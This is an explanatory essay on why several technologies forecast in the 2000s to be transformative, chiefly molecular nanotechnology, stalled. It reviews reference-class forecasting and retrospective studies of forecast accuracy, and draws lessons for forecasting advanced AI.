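# Why some technologies forecast in the 2000s to be transformative stalled, and what that implies for advanced AI

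## What was forecast in the 2000s, and what a reference class is

In the 2000s, many scientists, officials and writers expected several new technologies to change ordinary life within about twenty years. The most ambitious was molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build large, complex products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Others were gene therapy, home robots, medicine based on the human genome, and hydrogen cars. Most of these arrived late or in a reduced form, or have not arrived. Solar power and neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, did better than most forecasters expected. Forecasters of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research) often cite this record, but they disagree about how much it should affect their forecasts.

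### The mood of the decade

In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, delivered on 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a $500 million national nanotechnology initiative. He asked listeners to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, a memory device the size of a sugar cube holding everything in the Library of Congress, and tests that detect tumours of only a few cells. Some of these goals, he said, would take "20 or more years". He was bolder about medicine, saying most people already took it for granted that within a few years parents would bring a newborn home with a genetic map of the child's strengths and problems. He added that the new data might let doctors cure most genetic diseases before birth.

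The Internet was the obvious precedent. Clinton told the same audience that the World Wide Web had grown from 50 sites to more than 50 million in his seven years in office, and he credited early public investment in the Internet for America's lead in information technology. Market forecasts followed the scientific ones. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by someone who took a nanotechnology degree in India in the 2010s, quotes a 2002 projection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the nanotechnology market would be worth more than $1 trillion by 2015.

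Pessimists mostly shared the optimists' view of what was coming. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited a US government-sponsored report on "converging technologies". Its contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge and speed one another up, until people could use them to improve their own bodies and minds.

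In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicted a period, which he called the Singularity, when technology would change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. He expected overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he chiefly meant human-level AI) to bring it about. He predicted that nanotechnology-based manufacturing and machines that pass for human would both arrive in the 2020s.

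His argument ran as follows. Technology improves exponentially, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people project the present pace forward and set their dates too late, and experts who are deep in the difficulties of their own field do it as well. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate told him in a debate that self-replicating molecular machines lay a hundred years off, he agreed that they needed a hundred years of work at the current rate, and concluded that they would take twenty-five calendar years. (A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gets through a century's work in about thirty years, so he was a little generous even on his own premise.)

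The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is the step from computers to everything else. His best examples were the growth of the Internet, the sequencing of the genome and a computer's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, all of which involve handling information. A factory, a drug or a robot arm may not improve as fast as the computers used to design it, and much of the disagreement over AI's effects is about whether it will. *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, a 2006 review in the Los Angeles Times, raised a related doubt: the changes look fast on paper but reach social life "at a snail's pace", and many never get there for lack of investment or enthusiasm.

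### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take to finish, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's expert on curricula, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years. Minutes earlier, his own guess had been as optimistic as the others'. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but nobody used the book.

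The team first guessed by taking what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the inside view, in which the forecaster looks at the plan, the people and the obstacles and imagines how the work will go. Someone who takes the outside view ignores those details at first and looks up how similar cases turned out. Those cases are the reference class, and their outcomes give a starting estimate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, as Fox did when he didn't think to use the figures he knew.

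For example, someone who wants to know what a house extension will cost can add up the bricks, windows and wages. Or they can ask twenty neighbours who built one what the builder quoted and what they paid. If the typical neighbour paid a fifth more than the quote, a good starting estimate is a fifth more than their own quote, even though nobody can say in advance what will go wrong.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, made this into an official procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, and that cost forecasts had not improved in seventy years. In his method, a forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. For the UK's Department for Transport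 he used 172 completed road projects, of which four in five had overrun by 32% or less. A planner with a £100 million estimate should therefore budget £132 million to keep the risk of overspending to one in five, or £115 million if an even chance is acceptable.

Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises and optimism. Consultants who applied the new figures estimated that the project would need a budget of £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it.

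Details of the case still count, but only as far as they have predictive value. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a longer version of the method, in which the forecaster also makes an intuitive estimate and then corrects it towards the average of the class. In its simplest form the correction is:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

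Here r runs from 0, where the forecaster's own judgement has no predictive value, to 1, where it is perfect. The less reliable this inside view is, the closer the corrected estimate is to the class average. For example, if a rail planner expects a 10% overrun, the class average is 45%, and such planners' judgements have an r of 0.3, the corrected estimate is 45 + 0.3 × (10 − 45), or about 35%.

This arithmetic doesn't determine which reference class to use. Flyvbjerg recommends a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. He also concedes that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes with no historical precedent. Both concessions matter for advanced AI, which is unfamiliar and might have extreme outcomes.

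Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately skew a forecast to win approval and money. Technology forecasts are prone to both. In January 2000, Clinton was about to send Congress a budget that included money for nanotechnology, which gave him a reason to make its benefits look large and near. Scientists applying for grants have similar reasons.

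### What counts as stalled

A technology has stalled if, at the forecast date, it fell well short of what its forecasters promised, even if it arrived later. This definition needs a date, and many promises had none. Clinton's "20 or more years" sets no deadline, so strictly it can never be missed. Kurzweil gave dates, which makes his book far more useful as evidence than most competing forecasts.

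Some stalled technologies never arrive. For example, nobody has yet built a general-purpose factory that assembles products molecule by molecule. Others arrive later than forecast, as gene therapy did. Anyone planning around advanced AI would need to prepare quite differently for a ten-year delay than for a permanent failure.

It is hard to say whether a technology stalled if it arrived in another form. Tim Harper argues in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that other industries absorbed the field. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* lists what came instead of tiny machines: quantum dots (crystals a few nanometres wide) in television screens, the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and ever smaller transistors. The list is partly fair, but chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before Clinton's speech, and if every small thing counts as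 nanotechnology, the forecast cannot be wrong.

At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Ray Kurzweil replied that such drugs, which would work by blocking a gene in fat cells, were five to ten years away. The weight-loss drugs that millions of people take in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil was closer than Watson on the date, but he was wrong about the mechanism, and the drugs do not do what either man described.

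Behind each delay lies at least one bottleneck, and it helps to separate the kinds.

- A physical bottleneck is a limit that matter, energy, tools, scale-up or reliability imposes. In 1989 two IBM scientists spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours, or more than half an hour per atom.
- A conceptual bottleneck means that nobody knows how to do the thing, or that the picture guiding the work is wrong. Before doctors knew that germs cause infections, no budget would have produced a programme to develop antibiotics.
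- A regulatory bottleneck is a delay that comes from law, official approval or liability. From 1973 US rules barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, however good the aircraft.
- A funding bottleneck arises when money is missing, when backers withdraw it or when they spend it on something else. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, after crews had dug part of the tunnel.

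A technology can also lose to a rival technology that does the promised job sooner or more cheaply. The satellite phones that the company Iridium launched in 1998 worked, but ordinary mobile phones had already taken most of their potential customers.

To identify why a technology stalled, it helps to ask what would have happened without a particular obstacle. If twice the money would have brought the product out on time, funding was the bottleneck. If it would only have paid for more failed experiments, the problem was physical or conceptual, and investors left because of it. Kurzweil thought that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and seldom because the laboratory cannot get them to work. If he was right, the typical stalled technology should be a working device that lost to a competitor or found no market.

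### Why people compare these cases with AI

One good reason to compare AI with genetics and nanotechnology is that Kurzweil forecast all three in one book with one argument, so the fate of the first two bears on how far to trust his argument for AI. Other writers point to similarities in talk and money. An article on Gizmodo, a technology news site, compares AI to nanotechnology in the early 2000s, but AI has tens of thousands of start-ups where nanotechnology had 1,200, and hundreds of billions of dollars of venture capital where nanotechnology had billions. That difference could mean a larger bubble, or it could equally mean that AI developers are much less likely to run out of money before they solve their problems.

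Nanotechnology and AI are also compared for reasons other than forecasting. Scholars of innovation writing in The Conversation acknowledge that the two technologies are "a world apart" but compare the work of developing each one responsibly, including the fears of extinction that both have raised. For nanotechnology, the fear was of "gray goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines. The essayist who set nanotechnology beside AI considers what happens when a technology's public image fails. Nanotechnology survived the loss of its image, tiny robots, because the useful chemistry never depended on them, whereas AI's image, a machine that thinks, is also the product being sold.

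The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* argues that the AI boom differs from earlier bubbles because it rests on demonstrated returns, working infrastructure and rapid technical progress. This addresses concerns about funding but leaves open whether AI will hit a physical or conceptual bottleneck.

Others would use past forecasts of AI itself as the reference class, which excludes nanotechnology and hydrogen cars. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined these forecasts in a short study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and asked whether the field's earlier periods of over-hype should change present expectations.

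Another problem with the nanotechnology comparison is that people remember its cases because they disappointed. A class that people picked because its members failed cannot show how often technologies fail, whatever label they give it. If forecasters in 2000 had named a hundred technologies, someone looking for five famous disappointments would find five whether ten had stalled or ninety. Fox's answer was useful to Kahneman because Fox counted both the teams that finished and the teams that gave up.

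The same mistake can be made with successes. Kurzweil's Internet, genome and chess examples all succeeded, and a reader who knew only those would expect every sceptic to be wrong. Even Flyvbjerg's road projects are a selected group. He used only completed ones, so they can show how far a finished road is likely to overrun, but not how likely a planned road is to be finished. The famous disappointments of the 2000s are also not independent of one another. The same officials and authors promoted several of them at once, on the theory that each would speed up the rest, so five stalls among those technologies are weaker evidence than five unrelated ones.

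Cases chosen because they failed can still show how technologies stall: which bottleneck came first, how long it lasted, and whether money or ingenuity could remove it. To learn how often technologies stall, a forecaster needs a list of predictions recorded before the results were known, including those that came true.

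## How the technology forecasts of the 2000s fared as a group

*The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses* (Silberglitt, Anton and colleagues, 2006) is a May 2006 study of the technologies that might matter most by 2020. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, carried it out for the US National Intelligence Council, which advises the government on long-term trends. The study rated 56 applications of new technology and picked out 16 for closer study. Many of the 56, such as better water filters, never became famous as successes or failures, so the list is a fairer sample than a handful of well-known flops.

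RAND gave each application a date and a likelihood, such as "highly unlikely by 2020", so its ratings can turn out right or wrong like any other forecast. RAND called them "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", meaning studies of trends that do not settle on one future or timetable.

### RAND's two scales

RAND's experts rated the technical feasibility of each application, meaning the likelihood that it would be commercially available on a significant scale by 2020, as highly likely, likely, uncertain, unlikely or highly unlikely. They did this by reading scientific journals and judging how much progress laboratories were making and how much money was going into the research.

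Implementation feasibility covers everything else that determines whether people adopt a technology, including demand, cost, infrastructure and regulation. RAND rated it on a four-level scale. Applications that met a strong need in a large market and raised no serious policy dispute got the top rating, and those that did the same in a medium-sized market got the second. Applications with a medium or large market that raised a serious dispute got the third, and those with only a niche market got the lowest.

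RAND gave hydrogen vehicles its highest rating for implementation and its lowest for technical feasibility. It thought plenty of people would want them, but the remaining technical and infrastructure problems were too large to solve by 2020.

To choose the 16, RAND gave each application a score:

score = sectors affected + technical rating + implementation rating + 1 if it would spread worldwide

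RAND scored each application by counting how many of twelve sectors of society it would affect, such as water, health and defence, and adding three ratings that each ran from −2 to +2. The 16 applications that scored 6 or more made the list. Cheap self-sufficient housing was included with a score of 6 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 8, even though RAND thought it technically unlikely by 2020. Hydrogen vehicles missed the list with 2 − 2 + 2 + 1 = 3. The 16 therefore combined wide effects with a reasonable chance of success, although RAND had doubts about a couple of them from the start.

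### How the 16 turned out

The author scored the applications below from general knowledge of these markets, and another judge would score some of them differently. An application scores "yes" if, by the end of 2020, something that did what RAND's definition describes was on sale in many countries and served millions of people. It scores "partly" if it did only part of the job or reached only a niche, and "no" otherwise. How the product works doesn't affect the score.

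| Application | RAND's technical rating | Arrived by 2020? | Situation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap solar energy | Likely | Yes | Small solar systems on sale across poor countries |
| Rural wireless communications | Highly likely | Yes | Mobile networks within reach of most people |
| Devices for information access anywhere | Highly likely | Yes | Smartphones |
| Genetically modified crops | Highly likely | Partly | Pest-resistant maize and cotton common, more nutritious staples almost absent |
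| Rapid biological tests | Highly likely | Yes | Quick tests for many infections, including Covid-19 |
| Filters and catalysts for clean water | Likely | Partly | Home purifiers common, but upkeep a problem in poor villages |
| Targeted drug delivery | Highly likely | Partly | Some cancer drugs that home in on tumours, but still harm healthy tissue |
| Cheap self-sufficient housing | Unlikely | No | Demonstration houses |
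| Green manufacturing | Likely | Partly | Less toxic waste in some industries, little change in others |
| Radio tags on products and people | Highly likely | Partly | Common on clothing, rare on groceries |
| Hybrid vehicles | Highly likely | Yes | On sale from most large carmakers |
| Pervasive sensors | Highly likely | Yes | Networked cameras in many large cities |
| Tissue engineering | Likely | Partly | Laboratory-grown skin and cartilage for small numbers of patients |
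| Better diagnosis and surgery | Likely | Yes | Sharper scans, more keyhole surgery |
| Wearable computers | Uncertain | Yes | Smartwatches and fitness bands |
| Quantum cryptography (codes that reveal any eavesdropper) | Likely | Partly | A few networks and a small market |

Eight of the 16 technologies arrived, seven arrived in part and one did not. Counting each partial arrival as half gives 11.5 out of 16, or 72%. Several have made progress since, especially targeted cancer drugs, but as of December 2026 none has clearly moved into a higher category.

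RAND's ratings were somewhat predictive. Five of the eight applications it called highly likely arrived in full, compared with two of the six it called likely. The only complete failure was the one application it had called unlikely.

The 72% overstates RAND's forecasting skill, though, because much of the list was already on the market. Carmakers had sold more than a million hybrids by 2006, and Wal-Mart was already putting radio tags on pallets. Forecasting that an existing product will spread is easier than forecasting that someone will manage to make a new one. Another item, "improved diagnostic and surgical methods," was so broad that it was almost certain to come true.

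RAND was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. It expected solar power to become cheap through new cells made from plastics and nanoscale materials, but ordinary silicon panels made it cheap.

### What RAND doubted

Outside the 16, RAND was sceptical about several of the decade's most famous promises. It rated hydrogen vehicles and quantum computers highly unlikely by 2020. It listed humanlike robots and manufacturing by molecular methods as "wildcards", which it did not expect to be widely available but which would have large effects if they were. It rated gene therapy "uncertain", and by 2020 regulators had approved only a handful of such treatments. It was therefore possible to foresee at the time that some of these technologies would stall. RAND may have been less optimistic than their promoters because it had no product or research grant that depended on any one of them.

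The forecast was inconsistent on genetic medicine. It rated drugs tailored to a patient's genes unlikely by 2020, yet listed personalised medicine as technically feasible by then.

Some of the doubts were wrong. RAND rated immunotherapy as uncertain, but a cancer immunotherapy was among the world's best-selling medicines by 2020. Such treatments use the immune system's ability to recognise its targets. RAND also rated civilian drones as technically uncertain and expected them to have only a niche market.

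RAND gave the lowest of its 56 scores, −2, to the "robotic scientist", a machine that performs experiments. It rated the machine technically unlikely, with a niche market and an effect on only one of the twelve sectors. The technical rating was sound, since few laboratories had anything like it in 2020. The estimate of its importance looks much worse now that AI companies use AI for part of their research.

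### Military forecasts for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory ran a test with more forecasts and more judges. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and kept five that were specific enough to check: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on military technology, the output of an Army planning project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. From these they extracted 81 statements, including one that robotic ground vehicles would work as scouts.

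Ten senior Army scientists then independently judged the statements in the fields they knew. A statement counted as true if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

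The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering, processing and sharing information did much better than forecasts about things with physical effects:

| Kind of forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| **All information technologies (38 statements)** | **0.87** |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
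| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |
| **All physical technologies (43 statements)** | **0.65** |

The gap between the two groups is 0.22. If both kinds of technology were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 230 tries under one way of counting successes, and about once in 29 under a stricter one.

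The score of 0.76 depends on a low bar, because a single working system anywhere is enough for a statement to pass. One of the 81 statements is that a hydrogen fuel cell will power a vehicle. It passes because Toyota began selling such a car in 2014, although hydrogen vehicles were far from the mass product that RAND had in mind. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to judge, which probably raised the score. Some of those they kept were safe predictions that nothing would change, such as that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s.

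Other choices lowered the score. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will". They also kept contradictory statements, such as one that a gunship will carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no ground or air platform will, so a perfect score was impossible. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had foreseen.

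### Stricter tests

Forecasts score much lower when they have to get the date right. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, checked predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. A prediction counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated date. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1994 and 2006.

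On this test, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guessing would score 21%. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as those for ten years ahead.

The method of forecasting mattered more than how far ahead forecasters looked. Those who extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, while those who relied on expert opinion succeeded only 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND survey, so the 16% may be a poor guide to expert forecasts in general.

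Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic. But the comparison leaves out the most serious kind of optimism, forecasting a technology that never arrives, because only events that happened have a timing error. After setting aside twelve forecasts that missed their dates by more than 23 years, Mullins had a timing error for 236 of the remaining 423.

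The 37% figure has two other weaknesses. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, and Mullins could not determine the outcome of 43% of the usable forecasts. The choice of documents can greatly affect the success rate. An earlier study by the same firm, which Kott and Perconti cite, applied the same 30% rule to other technology forecasts and found that only 14% of those made eleven or more years ahead succeeded.

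The success rate also depends on who judges the forecasts. RAND's 1964 survey asked 82 experts about topics that ranged from medicine to the control of gravity. RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), concluded that many of the predictions had come true, such as artificial organs and automated translation. Mullins counted only about one in six as successes. They can both be right, because Bauman picked out interesting cases and ignored the dates. Some of the survey's wording was so vague that Mullins's team suspected they had misread it. For example, one prediction for 1984 appeared to describe the bazooka, which soldiers were using in 1942.

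The harshest result concerns lists published in the 2000s by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. In 2001, and every year from 2003, it named ten emerging technologies that it said would soon have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up the market for each of the 40 named up to 2005, mostly using 2015 figures. Only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, including nanoscale solar cells, which RAND had also considered promising. Funk excluded another seven, such as "enviromatics", as too broad to measure.

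Funk also found eight technologies that took off after 2003, never appeared on the magazine's lists, and had passed $10 billion by 2015. They included smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). Funk blamed the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who tend to think of a breakthrough as a new field of science. Most of the products it missed were new combinations of chips, screens and internet connections that were improving quickly and predictably.

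Sales are a crude measure of importance. Machine translation had become free and ordinary by 2017, but Funk excluded "universal translation" because no market report covered it. Natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers, was in the $1–5 billion class, and a decade later it is the basis of AI chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Funk made all these decisions alone, sometimes generously, as when he credited "data mining" with the whole "big data" market. A ten-to-fifteen-year deadline also favours products that can sell quickly over discoveries that take longer to produce sales.

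### What share succeeded, and which kinds

The success rates in these studies range from about 10% to 76%, mostly because the studies define success differently. The rate is about three-quarters if one working system anywhere counts as success, and a tenth if the technology must have a $10 billion market. Between a third and a half of the technologies were in real use at roughly the promised time, which is the test most people have in mind. Mullins's 37% is at the lower end of this range, and RAND's eight full arrivals out of 16 are at the upper end.

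An older list falls between them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Richard Albright later had eight experts grade them, and about 45% passed. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, so they were badly overconfident. The experts disagreed most about the vaguely worded items.

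The lead of information technology forecasts over other forecasts varies less between studies than the overall success rate does. Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's corresponding figures are 87% and 65%. If partial arrivals count as half, the six of RAND's 16 technologies that mainly handle information (wireless networks, portable devices, radio tags, sensors, wearables and quantum cryptography) score 83%, and the other ten score 65%. This scoring is too rough to give much weight to the close match with Kott and Perconti's figures, since downgrading pervasive sensors to "partly" would cut the 83% to 75%. All four of Funk's successes also depend on cheaper computing and faster networks.

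Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious". Albright guessed that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Mullins's result for trend-based forecasts fits this explanation. If it is right, a physical technology with a long record of falling costs should be fairly easy to forecast, and an information technology without such a record should be harder.

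## Molecular nanotechnology

When people began to forecast dates for molecular nanotechnology, nobody had built even a crude version, so they had no trend to extend. Their case rested on calculations and the example of living cells. Of the technologies forecast in the 2000s to be transformative, it is the clearest example of one that stalled, and laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about why.

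### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in a 1981 paper, popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* in 1992.

In ordinary chemistry, heat makes molecules in a flask collide at random, and the chemist picks conditions under which most of the reactions are the wanted ones. This gets harder as the product grows, because a large molecule has many similar places where another molecule can attach. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold each reactive molecule and bring it to one chosen spot on the workpiece, so that it could react nowhere else. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, on his newsletter AI Prospects, he gives the necessary precision as about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. Cells build proteins in a similar way,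 using molecular machines called ribosomes that join amino acids one at a time in the order that a gene specifies.

Nobody has such a machine, so Drexler proposed using crude tools to build better ones. He wanted to begin with proteins, because cells already make them with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes the first-generation machine he had in mind, a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules and move its printing head in steps of about a nanometre. Heat would shake such a soft device too much for it to position single small molecules accurately. But engineers could use it to make stiffer parts, build a more precise machine from those, and repeat the process until they had hard, dry machinery.

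The last stage is a factory in which enormous numbers of these devices work in parallel and pass their products to larger devices for assembly. Small machines move short distances, so they can work fast. Drexler's targets were for each device to perform more than a million operations per second and for the factory to make a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, meeting both targets takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

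Nobody could make that many one by one, so the factory would have to make its own machinery. Drexler's target was for the equipment to double itself in under 10,000 seconds too. Starting from one device, the 53 doublings needed would take about six days at that pace. An advocate could therefore expect decades with nothing to sell and then a sudden flood of products, so it was hard to treat a lack of products as evidence against the idea.

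### The forecasts

Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a few years before his date for superhuman AI, as the physicist Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter*, on his blog Soft Machines. Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group, thought the technology might take only ten years and saw "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades, according to *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), The Kurzweil Library's summary of one of his articles.

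Mainstream forecasters used milder language but gave similar dates. *Nanotechnology's Future*, a mid-2000s article in Scientific American, predicted that "molecular nanosystems", in which single molecules would serve as working devices, would arrive after 2015–2020. It also suggested that computers and robots might become extraordinarily small.

Kurzweil's date and the early end of Phoenix's range have both passed without a nanofactory. The late end, 2033, is still to come. In conversations with Open Philanthropy in 2014 and early 2015, Phoenix and Drexler suggested that a version able to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so that forecast is almost impossible to score. In 2014 Phoenix still thought ten years might be enough, eleven years after he first said so.

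### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, became Drexler's best-known critic. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, he argued, a machine must control every atom near the reacting spot, which would take a separate manipulator for each. Because the manipulators are themselves made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit together in a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to its manipulator and often could not be released in the right place.

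Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange in 2003. He wrote that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. Smalley answered that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water, and so could never make the metals and crystals that Drexler promised. Drexler replied that his factories would be dry and mechanical, and would resemble a ribosome only in guiding where molecules react. Smalley ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway machines.

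Drexler had the stronger argument about fat fingers, because a crystal holds its own atoms in place and a machine needs to control only the incoming molecule. He has since blamed the "pointless, toxic controversy" on fantasies about tiny fingers that move single atoms, although his own book *Engines of Creation* had promised machines that would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

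Stickiness is a harder problem, because it applies to molecules as well as to atoms. When a tool pulls away from the workpiece, the tool's chemistry determines whether its bond to the cargo breaks or some other bond does. In 2003, neither Drexler nor Smalley had experimental evidence to settle the question. None of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015 suggested that their exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

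### The 2006 review and Moriarty's obstacles

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, parts arrange themselves without outside guidance, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. The resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and moderately complex devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. Each added part brings another chance of a mistake, so beyond some level of complexity almost every product will be faulty.

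The committee also chose to examine Drexler's broader proposal. It wrote that his machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Experimenters had shown that a microscope could carry out some reactions at chosen sites, but the committee called scaling this up to manufacturing "daunting". It had trouble judging the proposal at all because hardly anyone had tested the key concepts. Engineers could model the tools on a computer but could not yet build them, and a calculation that a structure would be stable does not provide a way to make it.

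The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator.

The review concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems would eventually reach, or the best research path towards them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the long-term vision. Drexler describes these recommendations as favourable. Open Philanthropy called the review inconclusive, but noted that it identified no specific flaw in his calculations. Both descriptions are fair, but neither would have helped an official decide whether to expect nanofactories in 2025.

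The committee did give one rough date, the mid-2040s, for when industry would reach the scale of atoms. Chip factories in 2006 could make features 90 nanometres wide, and that width would shrink to that scale in about 40 years if it kept halving every five years.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes, gave a similar date by a different route. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he listed five continuing obstacles:

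- building larger objects
- producing large quantities quickly
- correcting errors during manufacture
- seeing what the machine is building
- mastering the chemistry of surfaces.

At that time nobody had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom while controlling the path of every atom. Moriarty said that researchers would need to know and control the chemistry at the end of the microscope's tip to do it. His optimistic guess was that they might build small 3D objects in about 30 years, by a method that could not be scaled up. He also expected silicon to be easier to work with than the diamond-like materials that Drexler's followers preferred, because researchers can prepare large, flat silicon surfaces with few defects.

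### Where the money went

Governments spent heavily on nanotechnology throughout this period. Their combined annual spending rose from $432 million in 1997 to about $4.1 billion in 2005, according to Scientific American. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) reports that US federal funding began at $464 million in 2001, peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015. It rose to $2.25 billion in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts total federal funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including $1.45 billion requested for 2026.

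Very little of this went towards Drexler's idea. The initiative has no central budget. Each agency adds up what it spends on controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, which includes coatings as well as molecular machines. In 2023, for example, agencies funded small companies to develop greenhouse glass containing quantum dots and anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets. Open Philanthropy found in 2015 that nobody was running a focused research programme on atomically precise manufacturing.

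*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, an essay by someone with a relevant doctorate, guesses that the whole world spends $10–100 million a year on work that is well aimed at advanced nanotechnology. The top of that range is about a twentieth of the US nanotechnology budget.

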